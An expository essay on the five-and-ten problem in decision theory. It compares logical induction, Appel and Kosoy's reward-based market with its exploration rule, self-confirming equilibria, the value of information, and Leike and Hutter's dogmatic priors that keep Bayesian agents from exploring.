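In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy questioned the idea of judging beliefs by whether traders could exploit them. She asked why an agent should care about losing to traders if nobody in its environment can make those trades. In her view, good beliefs matter because they help an agent achieve its goals, so standards for belief should follow from standards for successful action.

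This approach correctly identifies the fault in the five-and-ten problem. The agent loses 0.5 in reward every day because of the false price of the ten, and a standard based on reward detects that loss directly. The logical induction criterion does not detect it because no trader can profit from the error.

Demski agreed that the gap between trading and acting is a weakness of the idea, but he defended the idea because arguments about exploitation keep leading to properties that seem attractive for other reasons. For example, the limiting prices in logical induction obey the laws of probability. He said he would welcome a formal connection to more practical standards. He also pointed out that beliefs still play an important part in Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesianism. The theory uses partial models, which describe only some features of the world, and guarantees that an agent does not do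 much worse than the most useful of these models predicts.

Earlier in the same discussion, Kosoy had asked for a concrete case in which one of her agents would fail because its beliefs did not respect logical proofs. Demski did not think he could produce one. He thought her agents would plausibly cross the bridge in Troll Bridge, because they would eventually discard any model that kept them from crossing. But he objected that their crossing would not explain what the correct reasoning is. An agent capable enough to matter would presumably use logic somewhere inside its learned models, and he wanted a theory of how that reasoning should work.

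Demski suspected that a broader theory could contain both approaches. He suggested it might involve a market whose buying and selling prices differ, since infra-Bayesian beliefs use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers.

### Joining a betting market to a rule for exploration

Appel and Kosoy's paper combines parts of the two approaches. Its agent predicts with a kind of betting market, but the standard it must meet is about reward.

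A model in their framework gives, for each action, a set of possible probability distributions over what the agent will observe. Nature may pick any distribution from the set, and may choose differently each round, even to harm the agent. The model is true if nature always picks from these sets. Their example is a household robot that can predict fairly precisely how objects will move, but may know only a range of possible behaviour for people.

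A model's guaranteed value is the highest expected reward that an action can secure in the worst case the model allows. If a model implies that the ten pays at least 0.9 on average and places no constraint on the five, its guaranteed value is 0.9. If the model is true, the agent's regret is how far its reward falls short of 0.9 per round. An agent with low regret for every model on its list therefore earns about as much as the highest guaranteed value among the true models. This resembles the payoff theorem for BRIAs, with a true model in place of a hypothesis that keeps its promises.

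The resemblance is closer for problems with several steps per episode. Appel and Kosoy replace each model with a simpler one that recommends a single action in each situation and makes a prediction only about that action. Low regret for the simpler model implies low regret for the original, so the guarantee does not require the original model's predictions about other actions.

#### The market

The predictions come from an algorithm that Appel and Kosoy call the Robust Universal Estimator. Each model has its own bettor, and the algorithm sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a model is true and the odds keep contradicting it, that model's bettor makes a steady profit. No bettor's wealth can exceed the total, so the odds cannot keep contradicting a true model.

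Another bettor, a pessimist, wins when the market overestimates the agent's reward. It plays the same role as the no-overestimation requirement for BRIAs. This bettor is needed because models give ranges, so a forecast can agree with a true model and still be too high. For example, if a true model implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model but too optimistic.

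These arguments give definite bounds after any number of rounds. Inaccuracy here is the squared distance between the forecasts and what the model allows. With 1,000 models and a 1% chance that a bound fails, the total inaccuracy is at most ln(200,000) ≈ 12.2, however long the agent runs, and the total overestimate of reward over 10,000 rounds is at most about 470, or 0.047 per round.

The inaccuracy bound has the same gap as the logical induction criterion. It weights each error about an action by the probability that the agent takes that action. If the agent never takes the ten, an error about the ten has zero weight, and the market can be wrong about it forever.

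#### The exploration rule

Appel and Kosoy close this gap with a separate rule for choosing actions, adapted from the Estimations to Decisions algorithm in earlier work on bandits. The rule finds models that predict higher earnings than the agent expects and that the agent's likely actions would not disprove even if they were false. It then sets the action probabilities to keep the possible loss from such models small.

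In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the market forecasts 0.5 for the five and gives the ten a 10% chance of paying 1 and otherwise nothing. Of the two models on the list, one matches the market's forecasts, and in the other the ten always pays 1. If the agent only takes the five, it will never see evidence against either model, and it forgoes 0.5 per round if the second is true.

Let q be the chance of taking the ten. Each trial costs 0.4 in expected reward if the market is right. The market and the second model disagree about the ten by 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the squared Hellinger distance). The rule then minimises

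0.4q + 0.5 × ε²/(0.68q).

The first term is what the agent loses on trials if the market is right. The second is the 0.5 it would miss if the market is wrong, reduced according to how readily the trials would reveal the error. The number ε² is the inaccuracy bound divided by the number of rounds. For two models, 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, ε² is about 6/10,000 = 0.0006, which gives q ≈ 0.033, so the agent begins by taking the ten in about 3% of rounds. With a million rounds ahead, it would begin at about 0.3%.

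As trials of the ten succeed, the market's forecast rises. Once the forecast reaches 1, no model can predict more, so the rule gives the agent no reason to try the five. Like a BRIA, this agent explores an action only while some surviving model predicts that it will yield more than the agent expects to get.

Appel and Kosoy prove that the agent's regret is bounded by the loss from exploration, the market's overestimates and a small term for the chance of failure. In two well-studied classes of problems, this bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. For problems with several steps per episode, the best earlier bound grew with the number of episodes to the power 2/3. Ignoring the other factors, the bound for a million episodes falls from about 10,000 to about 1,000.

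Like the standards that Lattimore and Hutter studied, this guarantee does not protect the agent from traps, because any model that predicts a good reward in every round becomes false once the agent has fallen into one. Appel and Kosoy also ignore how much computation their method needs. This lets them obtain guarantees for a fixed number of rounds, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues, who assumed bounded computation, obtained guarantees only in the limit. Appel and Kosoy's market is computable for finite lists of models and observations, but they do not know whether any fast algorithm can match their bound for problems with several steps.

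## Whether an agent with such beliefs is rational

The agent in Garrabrant's example takes the five every day and earns 0.5, although the ten would have paid 1. Whether this makes it irrational depends on which of these we mean by "rational":

- No efficient trader can exploit the agent's beliefs.
- The agent is right about everything it observes.
- The agent does well by its own utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome.

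The agent is not exploitable, because its prices form a logical inductor. An agent that always takes the ten can also have such prices, so this standard favours neither agent.

The agent is also right about what it observes. It expects 0.5 from the five and gets 0.5, and its market learns to predict that it will take the five. Its estimate of 0.1 for the ten is false, but nothing it sees contradicts that estimate.

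By its own utility function, the agent does badly. After a thousand days it has earned 500 and could have earned 1,000.

A rational choice can turn out badly. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is 90% likely has made no mistake if the day stays dry. A defender of the agent can similarly argue that the five is the better choice given estimates of 0.5 and 0.1, and that those estimates fit all the agent's evidence. On this argument, a critic who recommends the ten is relying on a fact the agent has never observed.

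The critic can answer that the agent faces the same choice every day and could have learned the truth by giving up one day's payoff to try the untaken action. The dispute is therefore about whether the agent had reason to try it.

### Equilibria that rest on false beliefs

Game theorists call the agent's situation a self-confirming equilibrium. The economists Fudenberg and Levine proposed this concept in *Self-confirming equilibrium* (1993) as a weaker alternative to Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are exactly correct. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players need correct beliefs only about what happens when everyone follows the equilibrium. They can be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

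*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives a small example, simplified from a model by Alesina and Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and an investor then decides whether to invest. Investing costs 1 and brings in 2, and good luck adds another 2 half the time, whether or not the investor invests. Under low redistribution, the investor keeps all the proceeds. Under high redistribution, the investor receives 1 in every case, minus the cost of any investment. The government's payoff equals the investor's net payoff, plus 0.5 for fairness if redistribution is high.

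| Redistribution | Investor's choice | Investor's average payoff | Government's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Does not invest | 1 | 1.5 |
| High | Invests | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low | Does not invest | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Invests | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the government believes that the investor would not invest under either policy. It then expects 1 from low redistribution and chooses high redistribution, which gives it 1.5. The investor does not invest, as the government predicted. Under low redistribution the investor would invest and the government would get 2, but the government never finds this out. Like the agent that takes the five, it gets less than it could in every round, in this case by 0.5.

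In this game, the same outcome is also a Nash equilibrium. An investor who plans never to invest loses nothing as long as redistribution stays high, so the government's belief about the plan can be correct. Fudenberg and Levine consider this a defect of Nash equilibrium, since an investor who faced low redistribution would have no reason to carry out the plan.

The five-and-ten problem shows the difference between the two concepts more clearly. The agent's only opponent is what game theorists call Nature, which sets the payoff of each bill. Always taking the five is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because exactly correct beliefs about Nature would include the payoff of the ten. Fudenberg and Levine note that the two concepts can differ in this way when players have to learn Nature's behaviour from experience.

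People in laboratory experiments often seem to be in a similar position. Fudenberg and Levine call a loss "knowing" if players could work it out from what they see, and "unknowing" if they could discover it only by trying something else. The agent that takes the five has an unknowing loss of 0.5 a day and no knowing loss. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In these experiments, the proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing losses from rejecting ungenerous offers.

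#### What the concept defends

Self-confirming equilibrium explains why a false belief can last, but it does not show that a player should be content with it. In their 1993 paper, Fudenberg and Levine call these equilibria self-confirming only "in the weak sense of not being inconsistent with the evidence". In 2009 they call the false beliefs superstitions.

They also explain why some superstitions last longer than others, using the example of a dictator who taxes a peasant's crop of four units of corn. The dictator takes one unit in peacetime and all four in wartime, and war comes half the time. The peasant plants because this leaves 1.5 units on average, while eating the seed corn would give 1. An econometrician notices that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes bring in one, and recommends high taxes at all times. When the dictator follows this advice, the peasant eats the seed,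 and revenue falls from an average of 2.5 units to zero. The dictator can then see that the advice was bad and reverse the policy. This superstition was tested because it made a bad policy look good. A superstition that makes a good policy look bad lasts longer because it keeps people from trying the policy.

The defence is weaker when a player could have worked out the truth by reasoning. A government that knows the investor's payoffs can deduce that the investor would invest under low redistribution, without trying the policy. Fudenberg and Levine use the term rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium when beliefs must also fit what players know about one another's payoffs. High redistribution fails this test. Eisenstat's proof-based remedy for the five-and-ten problem is similar, since an agent that can prove what the ten pays can't justify a false estimate. The defence is therefore strongest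 for payoffs that the agent could learn only by taking the action.

### Whether the order of the traders is a preference

Another defence, from 2026 work on logical induction as a theory of agency, denies that the agent fails by its own standard. It treats the order in which the logical induction algorithm lists its traders, which determines how much money each starts with, as part of the agent's character. On this view, an agent that takes the five forever has a strong built-in preference for the five, so a utility function that ranks the ten higher does not describe it. A designer who wants an agent that prefers the ten can reorder the traders.

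The agent's program contains a utility function, Uₙ = Aₙ/10, which ranks the ten above the five, and the agent chooses using its estimates of that function's value. Reordering the traders can change the agent's choice without changing the function. The order affects how much utility the agent expects from taking the ten, so it is more natural to count the order as a source of the agent's beliefs than as part of its preferences.

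The two readings also predict different behaviour if the payoffs change. Suppose the five now pays 0.05, and the enforcing trader still holds the estimate for the ten at 0.1. An agent with a fixed preference for the five would keep taking it. Garrabrant's agent would switch to the ten, because 0.1 is more than 0.05. It would then receive 1, and the enforcing trader would lose its money. After that, the agent would keep taking the ten even if the five went back to paying 0.5.

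The reply to these objections is that the theory is meant to describe agents, not to judge them. If a preference is just a concept that helps an observer predict what an agent will do, then the agent has only the preferences its behaviour reveals, and a formula in its program has no special authority. Another part of the reply is that a bias that made the agent mispredict itself might not last, because some wealthy trader would push up the probability of the ten. In Garrabrant's example, though, the market predicts the agent's choices well, so there is no such pressure.

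An observer can correctly predict every choice the agent makes in the original problem by assuming that it prefers the five, and this is simpler than an explanation involving traders and called-off bets. But to predict what the agent will do after the payoffs change, the observer needs to know that it is maximising Uₙ with a false estimate. The descriptive reading also can't settle whether the agent is rational, because if whatever an agent persistently does counts as its preference, no agent can persistently fail by its own standard.

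### When a trial is worth its cost

The problem in Garrabrant's example can also arise without a market, for a Bayesian who updates a single set of probabilities on what she sees. Suppose she knows that the five pays 0.5, and she gives a probability of 0.9 to "the ten always pays 0" and 0.1 to "the ten always pays 1". Her expected payoff for the ten is 0.1, as in the market. If she considers only today's payoff, she takes the five, learns nothing about the ten, and has the same beliefs tomorrow.

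She has a remedy if she also cares about later rounds. Suppose N rounds remain, including this one. If she always takes the five, she gets 0.5N. If she tries the ten once, there is a 10% chance that it pays 1, in which case she takes it in every round and gets N. Otherwise she gets nothing this round and returns to the five. Her expected total is

0.1N + 0.9 × 0.5(N − 1) = 0.55N − 0.45.

This is more than 0.5N if N is greater than 9. With 100 rounds left, the trial raises her expected total from 50 to 54.55.

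Decision theorists call such a gain the value of information. It gives her a reason to explore even without a rule that forces her to. She also needs only one trial, whereas Garrabrant's exploring agent never stops running them. Garrabrant's original agent never calculates this value, because it compares only the two estimates for the current day. This omission is a better reason to criticise the agent than its false estimate, at least if its designer cares about its total earnings.

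The number of rounds she needs depends on how confident she is. If p is the probability she gives to "the ten always pays 1", and p is below a half, the trial is worthwhile when

N > 1/p − 1.

She needs more than 999 rounds if p = 0.001, and no number is enough if p = 0. If the rounds never end but she cares less about later ones, her patience matters in the same way as the number of rounds. With p = 0.1, she should try the ten if each round counts for more than eight-ninths as much as the one before.

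#### Stopping too early

One trial is enough to show which bill is better only because the ten always pays the same amount. Suppose instead that it pays 1 in either 80% or 20% of rounds and nothing in the rest, and she considers the two rates equally likely. If the ten pays nothing in its first four trials, the probability that it is the better bill falls to about 0.4%. If she discounts later rewards by 1% a round, another trial is then not worth its cost, and she returns to the five for good. A ten that pays in 80% of rounds has a 1 in 625 chance of paying nothing in its first four trials, so there is a small chance that she gives up the better bill forever.

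Bayesian learners typically stop exploring. Fudenberg and Levine observe that if Bayesian players think the world is stable and are not dogmatic, the value of further experiments almost always falls to zero. Lattimore and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI, a Bayesian agent, eventually stops exploring in some environments. More generally, no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior (its probabilities before seeing any evidence) does as well as the best policy on average in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter find this somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents have a principled way of choosing between exploring and using what they know.

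In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski hopes for a more favourable result, that an agent that explores for the value of information will explore enough if it believes exploring is safe. Belief in traps would then be, in some sense, the only obstacle to learning. He expects the result to require that the agent care almost as much about later rewards as about present ones, that it get good feedback about its utility, and probably that it not face problems like Newcomb's. He lists this as an open problem.

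### Fears that patience does not cure

Now suppose the Bayesian fears a trap. She still assigns probability 0.1 to "the ten always gives a reward of 1", but the other 0.9 to "taking the ten ends all future reward". Trying the ten now has an expected total reward of only 0.1N, because she cannot return to the five if it goes badly.

| Rounds left | Always take the five | Try the ten, if failure costs one round | Try the ten, if failure ends all reward |
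|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 54.55 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 549.55 | 100 |

A long future makes the trial worthwhile if a failure loses the agent only one round's reward, because she may benefit many times. If a failure ends all reward, a longer future raises the possible loss as fast as the possible gain. She then tries the ten only if she thinks ruin is less likely than not, and never if she is sure of it.

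Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such a fear can keep a Bayesian agent following almost any policy. They call the priors responsible dogmatic. The construction works as follows, with rewards between 0 and 1 and values averaged over the discounted future:

1. Choose any computable policy, such as "always take the five", and an ordinary prior that gives some weight to every computable environment.
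2. Define an extra environment, "hell". It produces whatever the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, and a reward of 0 forever after the agent's first departure.
3. Choose a small number ε. Form a new prior in which hell has a relative weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior has the remaining ε/(1 + ε).
4. While the agent follows the policy, hell and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so no observation changes their relative weights.
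5. A departure is worth 0 in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as the ordinary prior predicts more than ε from doing so.

We can set ε to 0.4 for the policy of taking the five. Hell then has a weight of about 0.71, so departing from the policy is worth at most 0.29. The agent expects 0.5 from the five, so it never takes the ten. The new prior still gives a positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one, but the agent never sees anything that would favour the true environment over hell.

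*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the ordinary prior's mixture of predictions. It pairs each environment with a modified copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. It then puts far more weight on the copy than on the original.

#### How much the result covers

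Leike and Hutter's result applies to Bayesian learners in general. An agent choosing among several options with unknown payoffs can get stuck on any option whose expected reward is above zero. In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, although guessing at random would get half. An agent that cares only about the next reward learns to predict well in this task, because threats about later rewards can't deter it. Patience therefore helps when an agent can experiment harmlessly, but it also makes the agent vulnerable to the threat of hell.

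The result does not apply to one important class of problems, in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other and becomes increasingly far-sighted. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally in such problems. This fits Demski's hope that traps are the main obstacle.

A programming language can give AIXI a dogmatic prior without differing much from an ordinary language. With ε at 0.4, a program from the ordinary language needs only about two extra bits in the dogmatic one. Dogmatic priors could still be dismissed as contrived, as a commenter dismissed the rich trader, and Leike and Hutter agree that such a language is unnatural. But a rule excluding languages that are hard to translate would need a reference language, and Leike and Hutter report that an attempt to define a natural language without one failed.

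A dogmatic agent satisfies two of the three standards in much the same way as Garrabrant's agent. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth, though its estimates for actions it does not take generally need not converge. Its choices are also the best available according to its own prior, so a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent cannot show that they are inconsistent.

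How well a dogmatic agent does depends on the prior used to evaluate it. Leike and Hutter consider a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. Under an ordinary prior, a dogmatic agent can score almost as low as possible. But for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a prior under which it scores almost as high as possible.

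We can therefore use the value of information to call some of these agents irrational, but not others. The Bayesian who fears losing only one round, has 100 rounds left and still never tries the ten is giving up 4.55 by her own reckoning, so she should experiment given what she already believes. The Bayesian who assigns a 90% probability to ruin makes no such error. We can criticise her only by saying that her prior was unreasonable before she had any evidence, and neither the betting standard nor expected utility gives grounds for that.

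### Beliefs about what a trial would reveal

An agent estimates the value of a trial from its beliefs about what the trial would show. Those beliefs can be false too, and they can persist because the agent never runs the trial.

A Bayesian can avoid the ten without fearing ruin. Suppose another Bayesian believes that the ten pays 1 in a random tenth of rounds and nothing in the rest. Her expected payoff for the ten is 0.1, the same as before. But she would treat a payoff of 1 as luck, with no bearing on the next round, so she expects a trial to teach her nothing useful. She takes the five however many rounds remain. If the ten always pays 1, a few trials would make her seriously doubt her belief, provided she wasn't certain of it, but she sees no reason to try the ten even once.

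Accidental trials can even strengthen a false belief. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that grant monopolies to a foreign investor on the advice of an international agency. Each country then produces a total benefit of 3 for itself and the investor. Now and then one country refuses to grant a monopoly, so the investor moves everything to the other country and the one that refused gets nothing. The agency's econometricians conclude that ending monopolies would reduce the benefit to zero. But if both countries ended them together, the investor would have nowhere better to go, and each country would produce a total benefit of 4. The agency draws the wrong conclusion about a joint reform from accurate observations of single countries, so it sees no point in trying one.

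Fudenberg and Levine report that when several players are learning, very patient players will experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens one step away from their usual play, but false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away can persist. A player who gets to move only after someone else's experiment has little use for what she might learn.

Suppose such a player gets a turn once in 1,000 rounds and faces the Bayesian's original choice, with a 10% chance that the ten yields 1. If she discounts later rewards by 1% a round, her next turn counts for about 0.004% as much as this one. It would have to count for about eight-ninths as much to justify trying the ten, so she takes the five. The player who made the first experiment then sees the result of that choice and may correctly conclude that the experiment is not worthwhile, although it would be if the second player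 knew more.

Looking ahead would not protect Garrabrant's agent from the enforcing trader either. Suppose the agent chose each day's bill by its expected earnings over the next 100 days. It would estimate its earnings after taking the ten from bets that hold only if it takes the ten today. That estimate should include the benefit of learning that the ten pays 1. But these bets, like the bets on the ten's payoff, lapse if the agent takes the five, so the enforcing trader can hold down this estimate in the same way.
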